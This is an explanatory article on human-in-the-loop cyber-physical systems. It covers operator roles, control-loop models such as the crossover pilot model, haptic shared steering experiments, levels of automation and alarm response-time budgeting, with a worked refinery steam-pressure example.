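# Human-in-the-loop cyber-physical systems: the operator's role, trust in automation, and conversational AI as the interface

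## People, machines and feedback loops

A cyber-physical system is a physical process joined to computers that measure it and act on it. Examples include oil refineries, power grids, airliners, modern cars, and insulin pumps that adjust their dose to the readings of a glucose sensor. In many of these systems a person still does part of the work. For example, a pilot flies the last minutes of an approach, or a driver takes the wheel when the lane-keeping system switches itself off. Engineers call such a system human-in-the-loop because a person's perception, decision or action helps keep the process under control. The operator is the person responsible for the process while it runs, whether at a console, in a cockpit or at the wheel.

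Engineers usually keep a person in the loop for flexibility. Piardi, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Role of digital technologies to enhance the human integration*, call people the most flexible element of an automated factory, but add that people's physical, mental and emotional states often make their decisions hard to predict.

### The parts of a loop

A refinery burns fuel in boilers to make steam, which drives pumps and turbines and heats the columns that separate crude oil. Suppose the steam runs through a main pipe at 40 bar, about 40 times the pressure of the atmosphere, and an operator at a console has to keep it between 38 and 42. (The figures are only for illustration.)

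The boilers and the pipe are the process. Control engineers also call this "the plant", meaning the thing under control and not the whole site. The sensor is a pressure gauge that sends its reading to the control room. The target value, or setpoint, is 40 bar. The controller is a computer that compares the reading with the target every second or so and works out how far to open the fuel valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that changes something physical. More fuel makes more steam, which raises the pressure. The sensor registers the rise, and the controller compares the new reading with the target. This is a feedback loop, because the result of each action comes back as an input to the next one.

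A very common rule for the controller has two terms. Write $e$ for the target minus the measured pressure. The controller then changes the valve opening, from its normal position, by

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $K_p$ and $K_i$ are constants that an engineer chooses. If $K_p$ is 5 percentage points per bar, a drop to 39 bar opens the valve by 5 points at once. On its own this first term tends to leave the pressure slightly low, because the extra fuel lasts only as long as the shortfall does. The second term adds up the shortfall over time, so it goes on opening the valve until the pressure is back at 40.

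The remaining two parts, a display and an alarm, are for the operator. The display shows the pressure, normally as a trend line over the last hour or so, next to the target and the valve's position. The alarm sounds if the pressure goes above 42 or below 38. On an ordinary day the operator never touches the valve. They watch, change the target when production changes, and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this role supervisory control.

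The system is cyber-physical because the computer's output moves the valve. An error in the controller's data changes the fire, whereas errors in a program that only stored last month's pressures would not affect the boilers.

Suppose the sensor sticks at 39 bar while the true pressure is 40. The controller calculates a shortfall of 1 bar and opens the valve. The reading does not change, so the second term of the rule keeps growing and the valve keeps opening. If the true pressure climbs by half a bar a minute, it passes the upper limit after four minutes and reaches 46 bar after twelve. The display still shows 39 and the alarm stays silent, because both rely on the stuck sensor. Even an operator who notices early cannot stop the rise at once, because the hot metal and water in the boiler keep making steam for a while after the fuel valve shuts. If a pipe bursts, the damage cannot be reversed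 later as a wrong entry in a company's accounts can.

Plants guard against this with separate sensors and with spring-loaded relief valves, which high pressure forces open without any computer. An attacker can also cause such a fault on purpose. *Overview of Security and Privacy in Cyber-Physical Systems* warns that cyber-attacks can cause physical malfunctions, with dire results in critical applications.

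### Where a person can sit

The operator's role depends on the system, and researchers have classified the possibilities in several ways that do not fully match. In *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, Samad (2023) surveyed applications including aerospace, healthcare, power systems and the process industries, and identified four templates, each with a different arrangement of person and controller.

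A person can be part of the plant, the system under control, as in automatic control of blood glucose. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes a design in which sensors on the body send readings to a smartphone, which can run the control algorithm and set the actuators. In Medtronic's closed-loop glucose systems, the controller and the actuator share one device. The patient also decides when to eat or exercise, and the controller has to cope with the effects.

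A person can instead do all or part of the controller's job. If the refinery operator switches off the automatic controller, reads the pressure and moves the fuel valve from the console, the loop still has all its parts, but the operator now does the comparing and deciding.

In Samad's third template, human–machine control symbiosis, a person and a machine control the process together. *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0* (2024) models one such arrangement mathematically. The machine commands one of a single plant's two actuators, and the person commands the other. Both work from measurements of that plant, and the designer can adjust how much influence each loop has. The steam operator arguably fits this template on an ordinary day, when the controller moves the valve and the person chooses the target.

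In the last template, people are among many agents, human and automatic, whose actions affect one another. Both future visions that Samad discusses appear to fit this template: city streets with self-driving and human-driven cars, and smart electricity grids that help to limit climate change. Samad (2020) called it "humans-in-control-loops" in an earlier version of the scheme, in *Human-in-the-Loop Control*. The later name, "humans-in-multiagent-loops", is better because all four templates put somebody in a control loop.

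The templates describe arrangements of people and machines rather than jobs, so one person can move through several in a shift. When the refinery operator clicks to take manual control of the valve, they move from the symbiosis template to the one that places the human in the controller.

Another vocabulary, common in writing on aircraft and weapons, describes people as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, depending on how much control they have. Authors disagree about what "in" means. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines an in-the-loop system as one that takes no action until a human approves it, which suits infrequent decisions such as planning a trajectory. On the loop, the person receives updates and gives guidance while the machine acts by itself. Out of the loop, the machine may get some instructions at the start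 and then works alone. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves "in the loop" for uninterrupted physical control, as when a driver drives a car, and uses "on the loop" for the ability to override. An operator who approves each change of the steam target but never touches a valve is in the loop by the aerospace definition but not by the regulatory one. The phrase "a human in the loop" is therefore unclear unless the author explains what the human does. In its broad sense, it covers any arrangement in which a person's perception, decision or action forms part of the control loop.

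Factories add a distinction of level. Fantini, Leitao and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Integration of Human Activities in Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate the worker in the loop, who takes part in making the product, from the manager in the "mesh" of connected systems, who plans production. At the refinery, the mesh would hold the planner who decides which boiler to shut down for maintenance next month. The loop needs unbroken attention, and a slip there shows immediately in the product. Planning tolerates interruptions but calls for more elaborate methods. Fantini and colleagues divide both jobs into the same four phases, and Piardi and colleagues list what people do in each:

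| Phase | Operator in the loop | Manager in the mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watch the machine and notice malfunctions | Follow performance figures and catch bad trends early |
| Determine | Find the cause and choose the next operation | Diagnose, predict, schedule and analyse risks |
| Develop | Process, assemble, transport, inspect or maintain | Put schedules and dispatching plans into effect |
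| Describe | Record conditions and actions, with comments | Record decisions and explain what went wrong |

The division affects what equipment each person needs. Fantini and colleagues suggest a fixed touch screen with buzzers and flashing lights for someone loading parts into a machine, and a computer or tablet for a manager who moves between desk and shop floor. Operators can need analysis too. One of their examples is a simulation tool for assembly-line operators, which predicts how different work sequences would affect delivery times and can recommend the best one.

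### When the system measures the person

*Theory of HiTLCPSs*, a chapter of Nunes and colleagues' introductory book on human-in-the-loop cyber-physical systems, starts from sensors that monitor the human being rather than the process. It sets out three basic processes. In data acquisition, sensors collect data about a person. In state inference, software uses the data to estimate the person's physical or psychological state, and may try to predict later states. In actuation, the system may act on the estimate. An open-loop system only informs somebody, while a closed-loop system acts on the surroundings or the person to reach a target.

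At the refinery, a wristband might record the operator's pulse and a program estimate fatigue from it. The system is open-loop if the shift leader only sees the estimate on a screen, and closed-loop if the software sends some alarms to a colleague when the estimate gets too high.

Industry has got further with the first two processes than with the third. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) describes a network of wearable sensors that predicted physical fatigue in 43 workers at a manufacturing site and sent the output to a dashboard. Models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others. Pereira and colleagues found no validated system that feeds live estimates of workers' condition into scheduling and lets the workers respond to the changes. Their search covered published, peer-reviewed work, so a company may have built one privately.

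Other authors use the same three words for something else. In *Natural Interaction Modalities for Human-CPS Interaction in Construction Progress Monitoring* (2023), people work for the system by collecting its data, supplying intelligence for state inference or moving physical objects as its actuators. Van Overloop, Maestre and colleagues (2015), in *Human-in-the-loop model predictive control of an irrigation canal*, studied a more extreme case, in which a computer makes all the control decisions and people take the measurements and carry out the control actions. At the steam console the roles are nearly reversed, since instruments and valves do the physical work and the person is there mostly for judgement.

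### What the operator knows, and how much attention it takes

That judgement depends on situation awareness, which means knowing the state of the process, what it means and where it is heading. Suppose the steam pressure reads 41 bar and is rising. The operator remembers that a unit downstream shut down a minute ago and stopped drawing steam, so the boilers are making more steam than the refinery uses. At the present rate, the pressure will pass 42 bar in about two minutes unless the fuel flow falls. An operator who knew only that the pressure was 41 bar could not tell whether it was rising or settling back after a peak.

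Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. Watching one pressure trend on a quiet night takes very little. After a power failure stops three units, the same trend competes for the operator's attention with dozens of alarms, a ringing telephone and a colleague on the radio. Workload also depends on the person, so a boiler start-up may take all of a trainee's attention but only part of a veteran's.

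Mental workload is hard to measure. Pereira and colleagues, citing a 2025 review of the methods, report that there is no reliable way to assess it across different workplaces. Completion times and error rates reflect many things besides mental strain. Questionnaires such as NASA-TLX, on which people rate the demands of a task, interrupt the work or rely on memory. Scalp electrodes track brain activity closely, but movement corrupts the signal. Researchers increasingly use heart rate and skin conductance, which bother the wearer less but measure workload only indirectly. A finding that a new display "reduces workload" is therefore only as reliable as the measure used, and two studies that disagree may have measured different things.

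### Three questions

Designing the operator's role in any of these systems means deciding how much of the sensing, analysis, decision-making and action to give to the machine, and who makes the final decision. In the industrial model that Pereira and colleagues describe, the technical system makes recommendations and the operator keeps the authority to evaluate and execute them. It is less certain that factories work this way. Clemmensen, Moghaddam and Nørbjerg (2025) reviewed 60 papers and interviewed industry experts for *Cyber-physical Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*. According to Pereira and colleagues, the study found systematic differences between how academics describe trust, oversight and control and how the experts experience them.

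Another question is how people perform once they have the role. A design may assume that the operator will notice a rare failure, believe a true warning, doubt a false one and take over smoothly. Only experiments, simulator studies and accident investigations can test these assumptions about human behaviour. Much of this behaviour depends on trust, the operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain.

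The newest question is how a conversational interface changes these systems. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can answer an operator's questions or carry out requests made in ordinary language. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) proposes software that changes a machine's settings in response to such requests, supplementing or replacing the touch screen. It notes that industrial machines, unlike phones, are expensive, potentially dangerous and often in noisy places. Some researchers have gone further and used the model as the controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, includes greenhouse studies in which versions of GPT-4o regulated the climate around live plants.

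For the steam operator, the difference could be whether they notice the stuck sensor. On a trend display, its readings form a perfectly flat line, which an experienced operator may find odd because real pressure always wavers a little. An assistant that answers "the pressure is 39 bar" omits this sign of a fault.

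## When a person steers the process directly

A refinery operator who takes manual control of the fuel valve replaces the computer in the feedback loop. Drivers and pilots do the same job much faster, and at their speed the person's gain and delay matter most. Gain is the size of the correction the person makes for an error of a given size, and delay is the time between the error and the correction.

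Engineers can model a human operator mathematically because the way people adapt to different machines is regular enough to describe. They once doubted that this was possible. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes an early report that called the mathematics of piloted flight "almost impossible" because a pilot who had mastered one machine would change methods on the next.

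### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel build the model from recordings, most of them of one professional instructor pilot. The pilot watched a screen that showed only the error, which was the gap between an unpredictably moving target and the simulated machine's output. To keep the gap at zero, the pilot worked a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. The experimenters then changed how the machine responded to the stick.

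| What the stick sets | Everyday or flight example | What the person does | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Aircraft whose autopilot holds a commanded attitude | Adds up the error over time, so corrects gradually | 0.18 s |
| Speed | Heading of a car at low to moderate speed | Corrects in proportion to the error | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | Attitude of a spacecraft with its damper off | Responds to how fast the error is changing | 0.43 s |

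The first row comes from a different person, a non-pilot with little training. The delay fell to 0.07 s with a machine that moved away from the target unless the pilot kept correcting it.

In each row of the table, the person supplies what the machine lacks. A stick that sets speed already makes the machine add up commands over time, so the pilot only has to scale the error. A stick that sets position does no adding up, so the person does it. As a result, person and machine taken together behave in nearly the same way every time:

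$$Y_p(s)\,Y_c(s) \approx \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-\tau s}}{s}$$

This is the crossover model. $Y_p$ and $Y_c$ are the transfer functions of the person and the machine, which describe how much each one enlarges and delays a wave of a given frequency. Dividing by $s$ means adding up over time, and $e^{-\tau s}$ is a pure delay of $\tau$ seconds. At the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, a wave in the error produces an equally large wave in the machine's output. The loop corrects errors well when they vary more slowly than this, but hardly corrects faster ones.

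A person who corrects more strongly raises $\omega_c$ and follows the target more closely. If the target's movements spread evenly over frequencies up to some $\omega_i$, well below $\omega_c$, the typical error is about $\omega_i/(\sqrt{3}\,\omega_c)$ of the typical movement. With $\omega_i$ at 1 radian per second and $\omega_c$ at 4, that comes to 14 percent. (At 4 radians per second, a full swing takes about 1.6 seconds.)

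Stronger correction also brings the loop closer to instability. Feedback works by opposing the error, but a correction that lags by an extra half-cycle, or 180°, pushes the same way as the error and feeds it. The phase margin is how far the loop stays from that point at the crossover frequency. Adding up over time costs 90° at any frequency. The delay costs another $\omega_c\tau$ radians, and a radian is about 57.3°, so

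$$\varphi_m = 180^\circ - 90^\circ - 57.3^\circ\,\omega_c\tau = 90^\circ - 57.3^\circ\,\omega_c\tau$$

Take $\omega_c$ = 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.20 s. The product is 0.8 radians, or 46°, which leaves a margin of 44°. The margin reaches zero when $\omega_c\tau = \pi/2$, here at a delay of 0.39 s. Solving the model also shows how long the swings after a disturbance take to shrink to a tenth of their size:

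| Total delay | Phase margin | Time for swings to shrink to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s | 44° | 1 second |
| 0.30 s | 21° | 4 seconds |
| 0.35 s | 10° | 10 seconds |
| 0.39 s | about 0° | They hardly shrink at all |

The model has limits even for fast manual control. It omits a small random part of the person's output, which McRuer and Krendel call the remnant, and it holds only near the crossover frequency. According to the documentation for MathWorks' *Crossover Pilot Model*, a component for flight simulations, the model is not valid for sudden jumps in the target. In the basic experiment, the pilot also cannot see where the target will go next. A driver who sees a bend coming can start to turn early to make up for some of the delay.

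### Operator-induced oscillation

Suppose a pilot sees the nose drift right and pushes the stick left, in a control loop with little phase margin. The effect comes late, so the pilot pushes further. By the time the nose responds, it is swinging past the target, and the pilot has to push back the other way. Each correction suits the error the pilot sees at that moment, but together the corrections keep the swing going. Engineers call this operator-induced oscillation, or pilot-induced oscillation in aircraft. It arises from the interaction between pilot and aircraft, so the same aircraft may fly steadily once the pilot loosens their grip.

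The recordings show early signs of instability. When the stick controlled acceleration, the machine's output contained an almost regular swing that was absent from the target's movement. McRuer and Krendel attribute such swings to high gain and a low phase margin. With that pilot's delay of 0.43 s, the model reaches its limit of stability at a crossover frequency of 3.7 radians per second.

More gain, like more delay, can make the loop unstable. With a delay of 0.20 s, the loop becomes unstable when its crossover frequency reaches 7.9 radians per second, about twice the value in the worked example. A frightened person who doubles the strength of every correction could therefore make a steady loop oscillate.

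Interface delay adds to the person's own delay. Cameras, radio links, display processing and filters on the stick can each contribute. In the example, an extra 0.15 s, which would be barely noticeable on a web page, raises the total delay from 0.20 to 0.35 s and cuts the margin from 44° to 10°. The person can restore the margin by correcting more gently, which lowers the crossover frequency to 2.3 radians per second but raises the typical error from 14 to 25 percent. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that took three seconds to carry out each spoken correction would make the loop unstable at crossover frequencies above 0.5 radians per second, which is far too slow for steering a car in traffic.

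### Sharing the controls

One way to help a person steer is to let automation steer too. The simplest method blends the two commands:

$$u = \alpha u_h + (1-\alpha)u_a$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_a$ is the automation's, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the person's share. Suppose a driver steers 10° left to avoid a box on the road, but the automation has not detected the box and commands 0°. The car receives 7° if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and 3° if $\alpha$ is 0.3. At 0.3, the driver would have to turn the wheel about 33° to get the intended 10°.

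In practice the problem is worse, because the automation steers back as soon as the car leaves the planned path. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving between Driver and Automation* (2017) simulated this case and found that giving the automation a larger share of control impaired obstacle avoidance and demanded more effort from the driver. A simulated driver who did not account for the automation's behaviour made no extra effort against it and avoided the obstacle even less well, although real drivers would presumably notice the pull and resist it.

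Blending the driver's and the automation's steering can fail even when both detect the obstacle. If the driver steers left, the automation steers right by the same amount, and the two inputs are weighted equally, the car goes straight ahead into the obstacle.

In haptic shared control, a motor pushes on the same wheel, stick or pedal that the person uses, so the person feels the automation's input and can resist it or give way. In 2008, Nissan launched an accelerator pedal in Japan and the United States with continuous force feedback for following other cars, according to Abbink's guest lecture *Shared Control* (2014).

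*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports a driving-simulator experiment on how hard the motor should push. The motor's torque was proportional to how far the wheel was from the automation's target angle. Holding the wheel 20° away from that target took about 2 newton-metres in the weak version and more than 6 in the strong one, not counting the wheel's ordinary self-centring force. In a third version, the driver felt the motor, but the driver's steering had no effect on the simulated car during the manoeuvre.

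Forty-eight drivers, 16 for each version, drove at a fixed 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane about one second ahead, and the automation swerved left to avoid it. The automation worked for eight obstacles per driver, then failed on the last drive. For half the drivers, it did not react to an obstacle. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic for no reason. The table shows the collisions.

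| Situation | Driver disconnected | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, automation works | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Obstacle, automation does nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| No obstacle, automation swerves into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Strong guidance prevented startled drivers from spoiling a correct manoeuvre, but also from stopping a wrong one. Drivers in that group said they recognised the false swerve but could not overpower the motor in time. The disconnected drivers could not steer, so their eight collisions were unavoidable. The differences in the middle row could easily be due to chance.

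Which strength is safer depends on how often the automation is wrong. Compared with weak guidance, strong guidance prevented about 18 collisions per hundred real emergencies and added 50 per hundred false ones. Ignoring cases where the automation does nothing, weak guidance would be safer once false swerves were more than about a third as common as real emergencies. That ratio is very rough because there were only eight drivers per cell, and a head-on crash may be worse than hitting a deer. But any one driver meets few real emergencies, so it would not take many false swerves to make weak guidance safer. The experimenters had also told drivers that the automation would always help, which probably made the failures more surprising.

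The usual alternative is traded control, in which the person and the automation take turns. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether sharing control avoids the pitfalls of automation. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulator in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*. Their 24 drivers overtook slower traffic, and on every automated drive the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers reacted faster with haptic shared control than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a somewhat longer time to collision.

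This supports haptic sharing, with some reservations. The drivers knew that the automation could fail. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary, and they detected the driver's response differently in the two modes, so part of the gap in reaction time may come from the measurement. Higher ratings for having sufficient control also went with slower reactions, so drivers' feelings were a poor guide to their performance.

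*Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation* (van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues, 2015) studied remote handling, in which a person operates a distant robot arm. It found no evidence that better force feedback helped operators detect inaccurate guidance or cope with it.

The automation's strength can also vary from moment to moment. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) tested steering guidance that adjusted to muscle activity in the driver's forearm. Among 18 drivers making double lane changes, this guidance lowered workload and the risk of leaving the lane compared with both unaided steering and guidance of fixed strength. In simulations for *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation yielded when the driver steered firmly enough and took over when the driver did not.

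I would not read too much into a firm grip, though, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' drivers show why.

A startled driver may also grip the wheel hard and resist a correct swerve by the automation. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest tying the automation's strength to its confidence as well, so that it pushes hard only when its sensor data are clear. That would not help against a false detection made with high confidence.

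### People in formal control models

Control engineers like to prove that a loop will stay stable before they build it, which requires a model of every part. In *Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues (2013) named three challenges in including people: understanding the full range of human-in-the-loop arrangements, deriving models of human behaviour from data, and incorporating those models into the formal methods of feedback control.

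Researchers have made progress on classifying the roles people play in these systems, but they haven't agreed on a scheme. Samad uses four templates. *Distributed intelligence in industrial and automotive cyber–physical systems* (Piperigkos, Gkillas and colleagues, 2024) divides the roles more coarsely into people who control the system directly, people whom the system passively monitors, and mixtures of the two.

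The second obstacle is smallest for fast manual control, where engineers can record thousands of errors and corrections in a few minutes and fit a gain and a delay to them. But even there, McRuer and Krendel list training, fatigue, motivation, instructions and vibration among the many things that can alter a pilot's behaviour, so a model of a rested pilot may not fit a tired one. Judgement is much harder to model. In the project description *Formal Models of Human Control and Interaction with Cyber Physical Systems*, Sycara (2014) complained that existing models were simplified and neglected realistic limits on human thinking. Mathematical models of trust have since addressed part of that gap.

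The clearest advances concern pilots. The original crossover model describes a pilot who has finished adapting. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) models the adaptation itself, with a simulated pilot that keeps adjusting until pilot and aircraft together behave as the crossover model predicts. It treats the delay in the person's muscles and nerves as known and constant. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) covers the case in which the aircraft's controller is adapting too. The human delay is then a major difficulty, because the model has to predict the future state of a system that is itself changing. Formal theory can therefore handle a person who is learning to steer, at least under these assumptions, but working out why an alarm has sounded is a different kind of task.

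### Slow processes

Most operators of refineries and power stations do that second kind of work. If the steam operator controls the pressure by hand with a crossover frequency of 0.01 radians per second, about one full cycle every ten minutes, an extra 0.35 s of interface delay reduces the phase margin by only 0.2°. A two-minute telephone call would reduce it by 69°, although a constant delay is not a sensible model of telephone calls.

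The larger problem is that the operator's actions no longer follow from the error on the display. When the pressure sensor sticks at 39 bar, a person who behaved as the crossover model predicts would keep opening the fuel valve, just as the automatic controller did. A good operator might look at the steam flow, suspect the sensor and leave the valve alone. That decision depends on what they know about boilers and what they remember of the last hour, which the model's gain and delay don't capture. The model fits planning even less well, since an operator who lowers the fuel before a unit shuts down is acting on an error that does not exist yet.

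For this work, the useful measure is how long the operator has to find out what is wrong before the process reaches a limit. With the stuck sensor, that was four minutes.

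## Dividing decisions between operator and automation

Whether four minutes is long enough depends on what the designers left for the operator to do. Confirming a fuel cut that a computer has already worked out takes seconds, but finding out why the pressure is wrong, choosing a remedy and carrying it out can take 15 minutes.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan define supervisory control, the operator's usual role, as intermittently giving commands and getting feedback through a computer that stays connected to the process. The supervisor's work starts before the automation runs and continues afterwards. Sheridan lists five functions: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience.

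Much of the early thinking came from undersea work, where divers were reaching their limits and nobody could build a fully autonomous robot. In the late 1970s, Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing a remote arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut. The arm grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the resistance exceeds a set level, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm lets go and repeats the cycle. Once the nut comes free, control returns to the operator, who can also take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

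Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways to divide a decision between person and computer. Their table ran to three pages, and most later authors shorten it. This version follows the list in FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
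| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it calculates that this is necessary |
| 10 | Acts alone |

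The scale combines how much control the operator has over an action with how much the operator is told about it. Up to level 6, the steps differ in who chooses the action and who can stop it. From level 7 upwards, the computer always chooses, and the steps differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards. A single number cannot describe a design that gives the operator a lot of control but little information, or the reverse.

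### Four stages at the steam console

The ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting, but a computer can also help with the work that comes before a choice. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

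Take again the moment when a unit downstream has shut down and the steam pressure is at 41 bar and rising. Here are three possible designs for the console:

| Stage | Manual control | Computer as adviser | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Instruments collect and display the readings | Instruments collect them, and the computer highlights the rising trend | Instruments feed the readings to the controller |
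| Analyse | The operator works out that the boilers are making too much steam | The computer predicts that the pressure will pass 42 bar in two minutes | The controller calculates the gap from the target |
| Decide | The operator chooses a new valve opening | The computer recommends closing the valve by 5 points, and the operator approves or refuses | The controller chooses the opening |
| Act | The operator moves the valve from the console | The computer moves the valve after approval | The controller moves the valve |

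Even the manual design automates the first stage almost completely, since operators don't walk to the pipe to read a gauge. A single number therefore can't adequately describe how automated the refinery is, although we can still say that the third design is more automated overall than the first.

The stuck sensor's false reading of 39 bar enters every design at the first stage. Under manual control, the fuel does not change unless a person believes the reading. The adviser recommends more fuel, which gives the operator one chance to refuse, while the automatic controller adds the fuel itself. But the automatic controller also makes thousands of small corrections per shift that no person would make as well. Automating the last stage can also make it harder for operators to recover when the automation fails. Participants in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and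 workload* (1999) recovered less well if a computer had been carrying out the actions.

In *Engineering Human-in-the-Loop Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gil, Albert and colleagues describe systems in which people can take part in monitoring, analysing, planning or executing. They recommend that designers decide early how to divide the work between operator and automation, and test that division with operators on quick prototypes before building the system.

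The contentious part is how far to automate the third stage. The FAA standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option (level 4). The combination matters because some high-risk decisions, such as venting a pipe that is about to burst, involve little uncertainty and may leave no time to ask the operator.

### Approval or a countdown

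At levels 5 and 6, the computer proposes an action and the operator can prevent it. If the operator is on the telephone and does not respond, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

A small calculation helps to choose between them. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and $q$ the chance that the operator does not respond in time. Assume, generously, that an operator who does respond always judges correctly. Approval then fails when the operator is silent and the action was right. A veto fails when the operator is silent and the action was wrong. If leaving out a right action costs $C_o$ and carrying out a wrong one costs $C_w$, the average costs per proposal are

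$$\text{approval: } q(1-p)\,C_o \qquad\qquad \text{veto: } q\,p\,C_w$$

The veto has the lower expected loss when $(1-p)\,C_o > p\,C_w$. Because $q$ cancels out, an inattentive operator makes the choice more important but does not change which arrangement is better, as long as $q$ is the same for both. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the veto is better unless a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as omitting a correct one.

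At the steam console, a mistaken fuel cut loses some production, whereas a mistaken fuel increase could burst a pipe. It would therefore be reasonable to let cuts go ahead after a countdown and to require approval for increases, even though the same computer proposes both. (The same choice arises when a language-model assistant drafts a command for the plant.)

A countdown also has to be long enough for the operator to use. If the operator needs five minutes to understand a proposal, a system specified as level 6 with a 30-second countdown operates in practice at level 7. Approval can similarly become a formality when an operator faces so many requests that they click "yes" without reading them.

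### The time budget

Any design that depends on the operator has to leave enough time for the whole response. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the operator's part into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. The process then needs time to respond as well, so the test is

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{process}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

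Akintoye and Harrow make a first estimate of the right-hand side, the time available, by dividing the difference between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change. If the steam pipe can withstand 47 bar, the alarm sounds at 42 bar, and the pressure is rising by 0.5 bar a minute, the time available is 5 divided by 0.5, or 10 minutes.

Suppose the operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to find the cause, 1 to decide and 1 to close the fuel valve. The hot boiler needs another 2 minutes before the pressure stops rising. The total is 9 minutes, which is soon enough to keep the pipe below its limit. If the operator doubts the gauge, asking a colleague in the field to read another one takes 2 more minutes. That check would expose a stuck sensor, but it raises the total to 11 minutes, and the pipe reaches its limit first.

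Definitions of the time available to the operator start at different points. The international standard that Akintoye and Harrow quote counts from the original failure. If the pressure started at 40 bar, that gives 14 minutes, but the operator gets no alarm for the first four. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines *Operator Response Time* as the time from the alarm to the moment when action is required. In the example, that is 8 of the remaining 10 minutes, because the boiler needs the last two to respond.

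An earlier alarm gives operators more time to respond. In its guidance *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks companies to set alarm levels so that operators can finish responding before the condition escalates. Lowering the steam alarm to 41 bar would give operators 12 minutes, enough to include the extra check, but the alarm would also sound during more of the ordinary swings that need no response.

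Real processes do not change at a constant rate, so Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates with a dynamic simulation of a column that separates xylene, a petrochemical. The column normally ran at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, with an alarm set at 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. They simulated a blocked outlet at the top and timed the pressure rise, then ran similar tests for an overheating compressor and a falling liquid level at the bottom of the column. All three cases left much less time to respond than the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends as the minimum for an alarm to count as a separate layer of safety protection, so none of the alarms qualified.

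By that guideline, the 10-minute steam alarm fails too, even without the extra check. Sums like the one that comes to 9 minutes usually describe a response in which nothing goes wrong, so the guideline is less overcautious than it may look. At the Salem 2 nuclear plant in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling to a new water supply after certain leaks, which took more than ten manual actions. The owner changed the procedure and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reactor owners, reports that the owner lacked adequate evidence for the shorter time. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the hardest case, a valve that failed to close automatically, so the test crews never had to deal with it. The analysis also left out credible operator errors.

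### Automatic protection

Some hazards develop too quickly for a person to act in time. If a blockage made the steam pressure climb by 10 bar a minute, it would go from 42 to 47 bar in 30 seconds. Cutting the fuel would not help, because the boiler takes 2 minutes to respond. An automatic system therefore has to vent the steam.

Engineers give this job to a safety instrumented system. According to HSE, it usually consists of sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as valves, that bring about a safe state. On the steam pipe, a second pressure gauge could feed a separate logic unit that opens a vent. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) cites a rule of thumb that a safety instrumented function should respond in less than half the time available, here under 15 seconds, and asks what justifies that margin.

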